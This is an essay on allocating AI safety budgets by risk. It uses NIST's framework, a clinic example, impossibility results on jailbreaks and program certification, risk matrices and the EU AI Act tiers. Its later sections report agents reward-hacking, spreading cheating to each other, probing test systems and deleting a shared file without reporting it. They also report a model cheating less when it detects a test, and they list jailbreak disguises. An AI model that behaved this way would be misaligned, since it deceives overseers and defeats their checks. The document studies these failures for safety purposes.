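# Allocating AI safety effort by risk when some failures cannot be eliminated

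## What it means to allocate safety effort by risk

Risk-proportionate allocation means giving more safety effort to the AI systems and failures that carry more risk. Organisations that build or use AI need a practice like this because they have limited money, staff and time for safety. The main alternative is a zero-failure goal, a policy of spending as much as it takes to prevent every failure of a given kind.

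A chain of clinics might run three AI systems. A medical triage assistant reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and suggests how urgently each patient needs a doctor. A customer chatbot answers questions about appointments and bills. An internal summariser turns staff meetings into notes. One safety team looks after all three, and one annual budget pays for testing, monitoring, human review and repairs.

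Suppose the summariser gets something wrong in one of every twenty notes, the chatbot in one of every hundred answers, and the triage assistant in one of every two thousand cases. A team that prioritised by failure rate would start with the summariser, even though a wrong note usually wastes a few minutes of a colleague's time, while a wrong triage suggestion can send someone home in the middle of a heart attack. Working on the summariser's last few errors also takes time away from triage. Splitting the budget equally doesn't avoid the choice, because an equal split is also an allocation, and a rather odd one when the harms differ this much.

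### The terms

Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity, which is the size of the harm if the event happens. *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk in a similar way. It is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for organisations that build or use AI.

The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. If the triage assistant handles 100,000 cases a year and errs in one of every 2,000, it makes 50 errors. If one error in 50 leads to a serious injury, the clinics should expect one serious injury a year. The summariser, at 20,000 notes a year, makes 1,000 errors, which at five minutes each take up about 83 hours of staff time. The triage assistant makes a twentieth as many errors but carries far more of the risk. NIST calls risk a "composite measure" but does not specify how to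 combine its components, which helps organisations that have only rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" to work with.

A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes a failure less likely or less harmful. Having a nurse review every "not urgent" suggestion is a safeguard, and so is a rule that sends any case mentioning chest pain straight to a human. Nurses get tired and patients describe chest pain in unexpected words, so some risk to patients remains even with both measures. This is called residual risk. NIST wants providers to document it, partly so that they think through what they are releasing and partly so that users know the risks they face.

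Risk tolerance is the level of risk an organisation or society is prepared to bear for a purpose. A risk tier is a class of systems or failures that must all meet the same safety requirements, so that a team does not have to argue every case from scratch. For example, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), a bank regulator, included illustrative risk tiers in a framework its examiners can use to judge how banks use AI in lending, payments and fraud detection.

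### NIST's argument for ranking risks

NIST argues for allocating by risk in one short passage of the framework, headed "Risk Prioritization". The passage contains several claims, some stronger than others.

Allocating safety effort by risk starts from NIST's point that trying to remove negative risk entirely can be counterproductive "because not all incidents and failures can be eliminated". An organisation can still eliminate some failures, if only by removing the function that produces them. For example, a chatbot cannot leak medical records if it has no access to them.

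According to the passage, unrealistic expectations may also lead organisations to waste scarce resources, or to allocate them in a way that makes risk triage "inefficient or impractical". Triage here means sorting cases so that the worst get attention first, as in an emergency room. A team that has promised zero failures has no basis for sorting them, because the summariser's garbled name and the assistant's missed heart attack both break the promise. The team may well work on whichever complaint arrived first.

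NIST cites no study to support this claim and hedges it with "can" and "may". The hedges are appropriate, because the promise does damage only if it determines how an organization spends its budget. A company that puts "zero harm" on its posters but still ranks its repairs by severity will suffer little damage.

Policies and resources should therefore track the "assessed risk level and potential impact" of each system. Risk already includes severity, but one reason to list potential impact separately is that estimates of likelihood can be badly wrong. The team then still gives attention to a system that could kill someone, even when its assessed risk is low.

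For organisations that have not yet measured much, NIST offers a rough first sort. Systems trained on sensitive or personal data, or whose outputs affect people, may need higher initial priority. Systems that interact only with other computers and were trained on non-sensitive data may need less. This sort does little to separate the clinics' three systems, because people read the outputs of all of them, so the clinics also have to consider how each system is used. The summariser deserves a low rating while it summarises meetings about parking, but it needs a new rating if doctors start using it to hand patients over between shifts. NIST asks organisations to reassess regularly.

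Ranking no longer applies when a system's risk is unacceptable. The organisation should then safely halt the system's development and use until it can keep the risk under control. NIST's examples of unacceptable risk are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and catastrophic risks. If the triage assistant is sending heart-attack patients home this week, the clinics should switch it off and have nurses ready to take over its work, rather than weigh its repair against the chatbot's.

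This stop rule is least precise where the stakes are highest, because NIST doesn't specify how probable a catastrophe must be before "catastrophic risks are present". Read strictly, the rule would halt any system that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, but under a lenient reading the decision depends on the developer's own risk estimate, and the developer has the most to lose from stopping.

### How the wording changed

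The argument about eliminating failures was a late addition, absent from the risk chapter of the initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated 17 March 2022. That draft did contain a blunter version of the stop rule. NIST wrote that when a system presents unacceptable risks, the question becomes whether anyone should design, develop or deploy it at all, rather than how to manage those risks better.

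The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), released for public comment on 18 August, advises against aiming for zero risk because "incidents and failures cannot be eliminated" (p. 10). The full text is on NIST's website in a copy with marginal notes by the consultancy Avanade.

Read literally, the draft wording means that no failure can ever be eliminated, which is false. It would also let a clinic manager who preferred not to fix something argue that failure in general is inevitable. The final text corrects the error by saying "not all", so the clinic has to show that it could not have removed the particular failure in question.

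NIST also softened its account of the damage done by trying to reduce risk to zero. In the second draft, it warned that this may lead to spending that "may exacerbate risk". In the final text, it dropped those words and warned of waste instead. Making people less safe is a more serious charge than wasting money, but the difference is smaller when the budget is fixed, because money wasted on one system can't be used to protect people from another.

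The stop rule also changed. In the second draft, it appeared under risk tolerance and applied in "some cases" where a system "presents the highest risk". Avanade's reviewer objected that priorities come from measuring risk, not from tolerance. In the final text, the rule appears under prioritisation and applies when the level of risk is "unacceptable". The new trigger is better because a company doesn't need to stop the riskiest of three harmless systems, but should stop every system whose risk is unacceptable.

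In UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022), Anthony Barrett and four colleagues urged NIST to keep the stop rule. They also objected that NIST's guidance on measuring and responding to risks, which had covered all the listed risks, now covered only "the most significant" ones. They argued that several smaller risks may be worth fixing because the fixes are cheap, and that an organisation should decide what to do about every risk it has identified, even if it decides to accept the risk. If the clinics' chatbot gives out an old telephone number for the emergency line, for example, someone should correct it that day, even though the triage assistant is riskier overall.

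In *Comments on the 2nd draft of the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, Travers wanted the passage to state its aim of bringing residual risk below an acceptable threshold. NIST's final text defines residual risk but gives no threshold for it.

### What NIST leaves to the organisation

NIST deliberately "does not prescribe risk tolerance", because acceptable risk depends on the use, the sector and the law. It says organisations should follow existing rules where these set a tolerance, and define a "reasonable" one where they do not. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary.

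Two clinic chains with identical triage assistants could both follow the guidance and reach opposite decisions about whether to use them, because the guidance helps them rank their risks but not decide how much risk is too much. It largely leaves that decision to the organisation, even though patients bear much of the harm. NIST acknowledges part of this problem, saying that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people have not resolved what level of risk is tolerable.

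The text may change, because NIST says on its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, released on 26 January 2023, that it is revising the framework. According to NIST, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The prioritisation passage mentions none of these, so the instruction gives no reason to alter it. No revised draft appears to have been published by early December 2026.

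In April 2026, NIST published a concept note for a version of the framework aimed at operators of critical infrastructure. In October, it released a draft on technology risk across whole enterprises, which NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) presents as a way for executives to allocate resources among competing types of risk. NIST has also changed its vocabulary, which matters when looking for these documents. Its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), updated in September 2026, uses that term for the field but still lists the framework under its old name.

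### The case for a zero-failure goal

One good reason to insist on zero failures is that the goal is clear. A single missed heart attack shows that the clinics have fallen short. If they instead tolerate an average of one serious injury a year, a year with two injuries might mean that the triage assistant has got worse, or it might be chance. When injuries occur independently at that average rate, about one year in four has two or more. It could take years to tell whether the assistant had got worse, and patients would be at risk throughout.

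A zero-failure goal also makes failures harder to excuse, because every failure needs an explanation. Once an organisation tolerates some rate of failure, its managers can excuse any particular failure by saying it fell within that rate. The people who estimate the risk often have a reason to estimate low, because they work for the people who would have to pay for the safeguard.

The deepest reason is moral. The patient who is sent home with an undiagnosed heart attack did not agree to the saving that made the error possible, and gets no share of it. Many people believe that an organisation does wrong by setting a price on that patient's life at all, however carefully it calculates the price.

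If the budget is fixed, that partly answers the moral objection, because the clinics are trading one kind of safety for another. Money spent perfecting the chatbot cannot pay for a second nurse on triage, and the patients whose conditions that nurse would have caught did not consent to that either. But someone chose the budget, and if the clinics made a large profit last year, the objector can fairly tell them to spend more. Ranking by risk helps the clinics divide a budget but does not establish that the budget is large enough.

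An organisation could still use its tolerance for some failures as an excuse. It can reduce this risk by writing down its tolerance before anything goes wrong and having someone outside the safety team check the estimates. It can also keep a zero-tolerance rule for failures it can rule out by design. The clinics could, for instance, never give the triage assistant the power to close a case on its own.

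### The steps in order

Allocating by risk comes down to a cycle of five steps.

1. **Rate.** The team estimates the likelihood and severity of each system's harmful failures and places the system in a risk tier. The triage assistant goes into a demanding tier, the summariser into a light one.
2. **Divide.** The team puts the next unit of money where it removes the most expected harm. This will often be the riskiest system, but a cheap repair elsewhere can do more good than an expensive one there.
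3. **Stop.** For each system, the team decides when a further safeguard would cost too much for the protection it adds. The British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is one test for this. If a system's risk is still unacceptable, the clinics stop using the system, whatever they have already spent on it.
4. **Check.** The team finds out whether the safeguards work in daily use, since, as NIST warns, risks in real settings may differ from those in a laboratory. Somebody needs clear responsibility for this, which is a matter for the part of the framework called Govern.
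5. **Learn.** Incidents and near misses go back into the ratings. If nurses overrule the triage assistant far more often than the team expected, the original estimate was wrong and the division of the budget probably was too.

The practice of learning from AI incidents is still developing. In May 2026, more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. The resulting report, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November, examines gaps in how organisations prepare for incidents and respond to them. It lists future work, including collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and deciding which duties belong to a model's developer and which to the organisations that deploy it. The clinics, which probably bought their triage assistant from someone else, would need all of that to learn from other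 clinics' past failures.

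## Which AI failures cannot be eliminated

In its case for ranking risks, NIST assumes that organisations cannot eliminate every failure. It gives no argument for this assumption, and whether it is true depends on what "cannot" means. The word could mean at least four things, with different consequences for a safety budget.

Some failures are logically unavoidable, however well people build the system. Suppose two patients type the same words into the clinics' triage assistant, and one has heartburn while the other is having a heart attack. An assistant that receives only those words cannot tell the patients apart. If it sends both home, it misses a heart attack, and if it sends both to hospital, it raises a false alarm. Testing the assistant more won't help, although having it ask each patient another question might.

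Other failures cannot be prevented with known methods but might be preventable with new ones. For example, nobody currently knows how to build a language model that answers nearly everything people ask and never states a falsehood. Limits like this are a reason to fund research.

A failure may also be avoidable, but only with safeguards that make the system hardly worth using. If two doctors read every message the triage assistant handles, they would catch most of its errors, but the clinics would then have little reason to use the assistant.

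The last possibility is that people can avoid a failure in any single case but not across millions of uses. Almost anyone can copy one telephone number correctly but would make at least one mistake in copying a million.

These meanings are easy to confuse. A manager who calls a failure "inevitable" often means that preventing it would be expensive, and should have to support that claim with figures. Even an inevitable failure may still be unacceptable, because the organisation can decide not to use the system.

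### Small failure rates over many tasks

Suppose an AI system fails in 1 of every 100,000 tasks, and its users give it 10 million tasks a year. On average, it will fail 100 times a year. Someone could prevent each failure by checking that task, but nobody knows in advance which tasks will fail. Checking all 10 million at one minute each would take about 167,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 90 people, and they would still miss some failures.

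If the failures are independent, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 10^43. A system ten times as reliable would still fail about ten times a year, and its chance of a failure-free year would be about 1 in 22,000. To have a 95% chance of a failure-free year, the system could fail only about once in 200 million tasks, which would make it roughly 2,000 times as reliable as the original. Testing could hardly establish such a rate, because testers would need about 600 million tasks in a row without a failure to be 95% confident of it, and that would take 60 years at the system's normal workload.

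The average of 100 holds whether or not the failures are independent, but the other figures hold only if they are. Suppose the failures come in batches of 50, perhaps because one faulty update affects many tasks at once. If the batches arrive independently and average two a year, about one year in seven would have no failures, and about one in seven would have 200 or more. A year without failures would then be weak evidence that the system had improved.

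Groups of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can fail in clusters. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone.

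Catching the cheat offered limited protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat. A failure rate measured on a single agent could therefore be far too low for a team of agents, even as an average. The result also suggests removing rejected work from the agents' shared record instead of only labelling it as rejected.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Large numbers make failures practically certain but not logically unavoidable. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) appears to prove that jailbreaks are logically unavoidable. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce material its operator has forbidden. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, published the proof in the May 2026 issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*.

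1. The operator adopts a policy that marks some prompts as unacceptable, and the system blocks them. There are infinitely many such prompts, because an attacker can always lengthen one by adding a harmless sentence about the weather.
2. A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof of it. It accepts only if the statement is true and it can verify the proof. Vassilev treats guardrails, meaning the policies, filters and monitors around a model, as checkers.
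3. Take a number *n* and a blocked prompt *x*, and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits". If *x* is one word repeated a million times, a very short program can print it. If *x* is a long jumble of letters, the program more or less has to contain the whole jumble. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
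4. Now write a search program. It goes through the blocked prompts and the possible proofs, starting with the shortest, until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt. It then prints that prompt and stops. The program has to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down, and the rest of it has a fixed length.
5. Let *n* be a million, and suppose the fixed part takes 50,000 bits. The search program is then about 50,020 bits long. If it ever printed a prompt, it would be a short program printing something that only programs of more than a million bits can print. That is a contradiction, so the search never ends. The checker never accepts a proof of the statement for any prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

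This part of the argument is sound, provided a computer can list the blocked prompts. It applies a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974.

### From the proof to "some prompt will always get through"

Vassilev concludes from this result that some adversarial prompts "will evade any policy". NIST repeated the conclusion in June 2026, when it said that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules, and that attackers only have to find it.

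The conclusion does not follow. The statement that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the programs that print a prompt, but a guardrail only has to detect whether the prompt is a request for something like bomb-making instructions. Also, every prompt *x* in the proof comes from the set that the policy, by Vassilev's definition, "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the proof concerns prompts that the system has already blocked.

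A filter that blocks every prompt shows the gap. All five steps apply to it, since it blocks infinitely many prompts and no checker can verify the statement about program length for any of them when *n* is large. The theorem is therefore true of this filter, even though nobody can jailbreak the system behind it.

But nobody can use that system. The clinics could take a less extreme step and replace their chatbot's text box with ten buttons, each leading to an answer a person has approved. No prompt could jailbreak that chatbot, but patients could ask it only ten things. A theorem that establishes a real limit must therefore cover usefulness as well as safety, by showing that no filter can let through every acceptable prompt while stopping every unacceptable one. Vassilev's theorem doesn't require a filter to let anything through.

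The version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length, also has a problem. In one case of its proof, short programs can print every blocked prompt, which makes the statement false. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't verify the statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and a checker should reject a false one.

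The claim that attackers will get through may still be true of today's models, for reasons unrelated to Gödel. Vassilev describes many ways to disguise a harmful request, including poetry, role-play, gradual escalation over a conversation, and pictures made of text characters. The security startup Gray Swan pays the public to find attacks that work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 successful attacks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. In a contest in November 2026, the most resistant of 24 models failed in 0.3% of attempts. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker with 1,000 tries would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

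Jailbreaks look unavoidable with known methods, especially over many attempts, but nobody has shown that they are logically unavoidable for a useful system. Research on stopping them altogether might therefore succeed, whereas a proof that they are unavoidable would make funding it a waste of money.

Vassilev's practical advice is sound even without the theorem. Organisations should employ red teams to find working attacks before real attackers do, keep updating their guardrails, limit the damage an attack can do, and recover from it quickly. Attackers adapt to each of these measures, which makes it harder to decide how to divide a safety budget.

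### Certifying that a program is safe

A theorem from November 2026 comes closer to the kind of limit Vassilev's conclusion requires. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code alone, whether each may run. One operation, which Pérez-Acle calls opening the safe, is forbidden. The gatekeeper may use any finite rulebook, provided a machine can check the evidence for every verdict in finite time.

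The gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the unsafe program until the safe opens, but it cannot certify every safe program. For example, a program might search for the solution to a puzzle and open the safe only if it finds one. That program is safe exactly when its search never ends. A rulebook that could certify all the safe programs of this form would identify every computation that never ends. Running the others would identify every computation that does end, so the two methods together would determine whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this.

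One of Pérez-Acle's example programs looks for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but no one had proved it when Pérez-Acle wrote. Although the program is only a few lines long, no gatekeeper could certify it without settling the conjecture.

Under this rule, a gatekeeper that runs only the programs it can certify will never let one open the safe, but the theorem implies that it will reject some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a harmless program that will be rejected under any reliable rulebook. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A reliable rulebook cannot contain that certificate, so the program never opens the safe and the gatekeeper never approves it.

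Engineers already accept this trade in the Linux operating system, which lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into its core. A verifier rejects any program it cannot prove safe.

The share of permitted programs that a cautious gatekeeper fails to approve depends on the rule and the method. Pérez-Acle tested very crude approval lists on every possible machine with three to five internal states. The lists never approved a forbidden machine, but the share of permitted machines they approved fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the number of states rose from three to five. For a confidentiality rule, under which a program's published output must not depend on a secret, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%.

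Checkers that gave a verdict only when they had conclusive evidence did better. On 483,641 short programs, they settled 98.2% of cases for the safety rule and made no errors. For confidentiality, they settled 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification Pérez-Acle could establish, also without errors. Awkward cases were rare among random programs, but they are certain when someone writes a program to defeat a particular gatekeeper. This is a good reason not to judge a gatekeeper by its average performance alone.

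Rejecting programs is no longer a complete solution once the system has a duty to respond. Pérez-Acle also considers the rule that every request must eventually get an answer. A program that does nothing breaks this rule, and no rulebook can confirm every program that obeys it or every program that violates it.

These results apply to events that can be specified in advance. The clinics can specify closing a case, for example, and withhold that power from the assistant. But they cannot write sending home a patient who is having a heart attack as an operation in a program, because whether it has happened depends on the patient's heart. The clinics have to count such failures to learn how common they are and how far they can be reduced.

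### How often current agents cheat

Cheating is one of the failures that researchers now count regularly. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, and published results for 20 models in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case. An agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

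The table gives a selection of the rates reported by Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
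| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order near the top of the table may be partly due to chance. But the highest rate, 62.8%, is nearly eighty times the lowest, 0.8%, and chance cannot explain a gap that large. Much of this failure must be reducible, because some developers have already reduced it. A company whose agent cheats in half its runs could switch to one that cheats in one run in a hundred, so it cannot reasonably call the cheating inevitable.

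A few sentences of instructions can reduce cheating by AI models without eliminating it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the cheating rate by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more after some of the warnings. The method of cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the systems that ran the test.

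None of the models in Gray Swan's table reached zero, and a measured zero would not prove much. If testers see no cheating in 500 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60,000 failures in 10 million tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Testers also miss some cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used another language model to read agents' reasoning and actions and flag violations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* advises readers to treat the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook some cases. Asking the agents is not a reliable alternative. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, when AISI asked the models whether they had cheated, they called their conduct wrong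 less than half the time.

A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. The LessWrong user peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a scenario built to tempt it, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one deliberately chosen scenario. Still, it is a reason to doubt that Fable 5.2's 4.1% on Gray Swan's test will carry over to ordinary use.

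A lower rate of cheating doesn't guarantee less harm. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant. More capable models may find ways to cheat that are harder to detect and more damaging when they work.

### Guessing, and the cost of abstaining

A model can avoid factual errors by declining to answer, but it cannot avoid cheating this way. A model that says "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, and neither does a system that answers only from a list of verified facts. Factual errors are therefore logically avoidable, but in practice an organisation has to work out how much usefulness it must give up to avoid them.

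The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis uses its AA-Omniscience test to measure how often models guess when they should abstain. The measure is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. In results from October and November 2026, the share was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

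A model that knows more can still guess when it doesn't know the answer. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 gave a higher share of correct answers than Astra on the same test. Developers also have some incentive to prioritise accuracy over avoiding wrong guesses. In the overall ranking of models that Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the score and avoiding wrong guesses for 5%.

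The guessing rate can be misleading on its own because it leaves out the questions a model gets right. A well-informed model might answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and guess on 59% of the other 40, giving about 24 wrong answers and 16 abstentions. A cautious model might answer 40 correctly and guess on 4% of the other 60, giving only two or three wrong answers but leaving about 58 questions unanswered. The cautious model is better for checking drug doses, but the well-informed one is probably more useful for suggesting names for a staff newsletter.

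The clinics' triage assistant abstains by passing the patient to a nurse. Suppose it refers the 5% of its 100,000 yearly cases that it is least sure about, and these include 40 of the 50 errors it would otherwise make. At six minutes a case, the nurses spend 500 hours a year on referrals. If they judge those cases correctly, ten errors remain.

The assistant was confident and wrong in those ten cases, so catching them by abstaining more would take many more referrals. Abstention works well only to the extent that a system is unsure when it is wrong. If the assistant had to refer half of all its cases to catch another five, the nurses would spend 5,000 hours a year on referrals, ten times as many as before.

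Declining to judge a case also requires someone to take over. If no nurse is on duty at three in the morning, the patient may wait until the clinic opens, and a patient with a heart attack may not survive the wait. The clinics have to count that harm too, even though the assistant said nothing false.

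## Rating risk and placing a system in a tier

Failure counts like those for the triage assistant cover only likelihood, and a risk rating also depends on severity. The usual procedure is to describe the use, list the harms, estimate the severity and likelihood of each, combine the estimates, and assign a tier with its own requirements.

### From a description to a tier

The description of a system's use comes first because a risk rating holds only for that use. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) borrows the operational design domain from self-driving cars. This is a written account of the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car shown to drive safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets in snow. The clinics' description might say that the triage assistant reads typed English messages from adult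 patients while a nurse is on duty. The rating would then not cover a parent's message about a baby.

Khlaaf's template then gives each hazard (a condition that can lead to harm) its own row. The columns include the hazard's source, the event that triggers it, the people involved and the likely effects. One sample row concerns a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represented some groups. The trigger is someone using the classifier on darker skin, and the effect is a higher chance that it labels a cancer benign.

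The list should also include harms that a system causes when it works as intended, which Khlaaf thinks AI developers neglect. A triage assistant built to reduce emergency visits could meet its target by keeping sick people at home.

Khlaaf rates severity in four categories adapted from a US military standard. The lowest covers injuries without lasting harm, and the highest includes death and permanent total disability. The highest category has no upper limit, so a failure that kills one patient gets the same severity rating as one that kills ten thousand.

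Likelihood is harder to estimate. Khlaaf offers five bands, from "frequent" to "improbable", but regards choosing the right one for an AI system as an open problem. Engineers can measure how often a valve sticks, because valves fail more or less at random. But a software flaw produces the same failure whenever the conditions for it recur, so how often the failure occurs depends on how often users create those conditions.

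The likelihood rating also depends on the unit, such as a case or a year, so a team that doesn't fix the unit beforehand can get almost any rating it likes. The triage assistant causes about one serious injury per 100,000 cases, a likelihood of 0.001% per case, which most people would call improbable. But the clinics handle 100,000 cases a year, so if injuries occur independently, the chance of at least one in a year is about 63%.

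A team with no failure counts can start with NIST's rough initial sort, which considers whether a system interacts with people, uses sensitive data or affects people. NIST also says that a risk that can't be measured isn't necessarily high or low. The form should therefore clearly show when a risk has not been measured, because a tired reviewer will tend to read a blank as "low".

NIST also wants a human baseline for systems that replace or assist people. If nurses working alone would miss one urgent case in 1,000, an assistant that misses one in 2,000 may be an improvement. The comparison is complicated, though, because the assistant may miss different patients, including some whom any nurse would have sent straight to hospital.

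Once the team has rated every hazard, it can place the system in a tier based on the worst hazard. This rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the combined risk of many moderate hazards. The clinics' top tier might require a nurse's review of every "not urgent" suggestion, a monthly audit of closed cases, and the medical director's signature before any change. The bottom tier might require only a yearly check and an address for complaints.

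Khlaaf's template has one column for the risk rating before safeguards and another for the rating afterwards, and the first should determine the tier. Suppose nurse review lowers the triage assistant's rating from severe to modest. If the clinics then moved it to a lower tier that doesn't require nurse review, they would remove the safeguard that justified the move. The second rating is for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. Khlaaf tells teams to add safeguards and re-rate until they have eliminated "all undesirable risk", but teams must still decide which risks are undesirable.

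### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

Many teams combine severity and likelihood with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood bands along one side and severity bands along the other. Khlaaf's matrix has 20 cells, from 1A (catastrophic and frequent) to 4E (negligible and improbable), and the skin-cancer hazard is in 2B. Much of the matrix's appeal is that people who can't agree on a probability can often agree on a cell.

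In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. This can happen, for example, with two likelihood bands, 1 to 10% and 10 to 100%, and one severity band, $1 million to $10 million.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Rank in the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11% | $1.1 million | $121,000 | Higher |
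| B | 9% | $9 million | $810,000 | Lower |

The two hazards share a severity band, so the matrix ranks them on likelihood alone and puts A first, even though B's expected loss is almost seven times as large. The ranking ignores an eightfold difference in severity but reflects a two-point difference in likelihood, because only the difference in likelihood crosses a boundary between bands.

How often this happens depends on the hazards. If they were spread evenly over the two cells on a logarithmic scale, with no relation between likelihood and severity, the matrix would misrank only about one pair in 24. But frequent failures are often mild, and severe ones are often rare. Suppose every hazard above the 10% line has a likelihood of 10 to 12% and costs $1 million to $2 million, while every hazard below it has a likelihood of 8 to 10% and costs $5 million to $10 million. The first group's expected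 losses are at most $240,000 and the second group's are at least $400,000, so the matrix ranks every pair wrongly, while a coin toss would get half of them right. Cox made the general point that a matrix can be worse than useless when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated.

One reply is to use finer scales. If a team splits each tenfold band into two equal steps on a logarithmic scale and scores hazards by adding the band numbers, A and B tie. With three steps per band, B ranks above A, as it should. But fine bands need good estimates. A team that knows only that a likelihood is between 3% and 30% can't tell which narrow band it belongs in.

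A more direct reply is to drop the bands and multiply the estimates, keeping a range around each. If both likelihoods could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, A's expected loss is between about $60,000 and $240,000, and B's is between about $400,000 and $1.6 million. The ranges do not overlap, so B ranks first despite the uncertainty. When the ranges do overlap, the team can see that it doesn't know the order, which a matrix would have hidden. Critics rightly worry that people will take a guess more seriously when it is stated in dollars.

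The third reply is to keep the matrix for screening only. Cells that are far apart cannot be in the wrong order. A hazard with at most a 10% chance of costing at most $100,000 has an expected loss of no more than $10,000, while every hazard in A's cell has an expected loss of at least $100,000. The clinics can use a matrix to see that the triage assistant matters more than the summariser, then estimate the risks directly wherever two hazards are close or a line between cells decides the tier. This seems the best use of a matrix, because the clinics then need careful numbers only where they could change a decision.

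### The European Union's tiers

Legislators have mostly assigned tiers by how a system is used, rather than with matrices. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the most developed example. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

| Tier | Examples | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring; scraping the internet to build face-recognition databases | Nobody may do it | February 2025 for eight practices, 2 December 2026 for a ninth |
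| High | CV sorting; credit scoring; emergency patient triage | Risk management, data governance, human oversight and other duties | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Limited | Customer chatbots | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal | Most other systems | No duties specific to the tier | – |

The ninth ban covers AI that generates sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The European Union added it through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the law's recitals, the ban covers a system not intended for such images only if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards can count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently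 reduce their likelihood. Even for this material, then, the EU does not require general-purpose image generators never to fail, and a provider whose good filter fails once has not necessarily broken the law.

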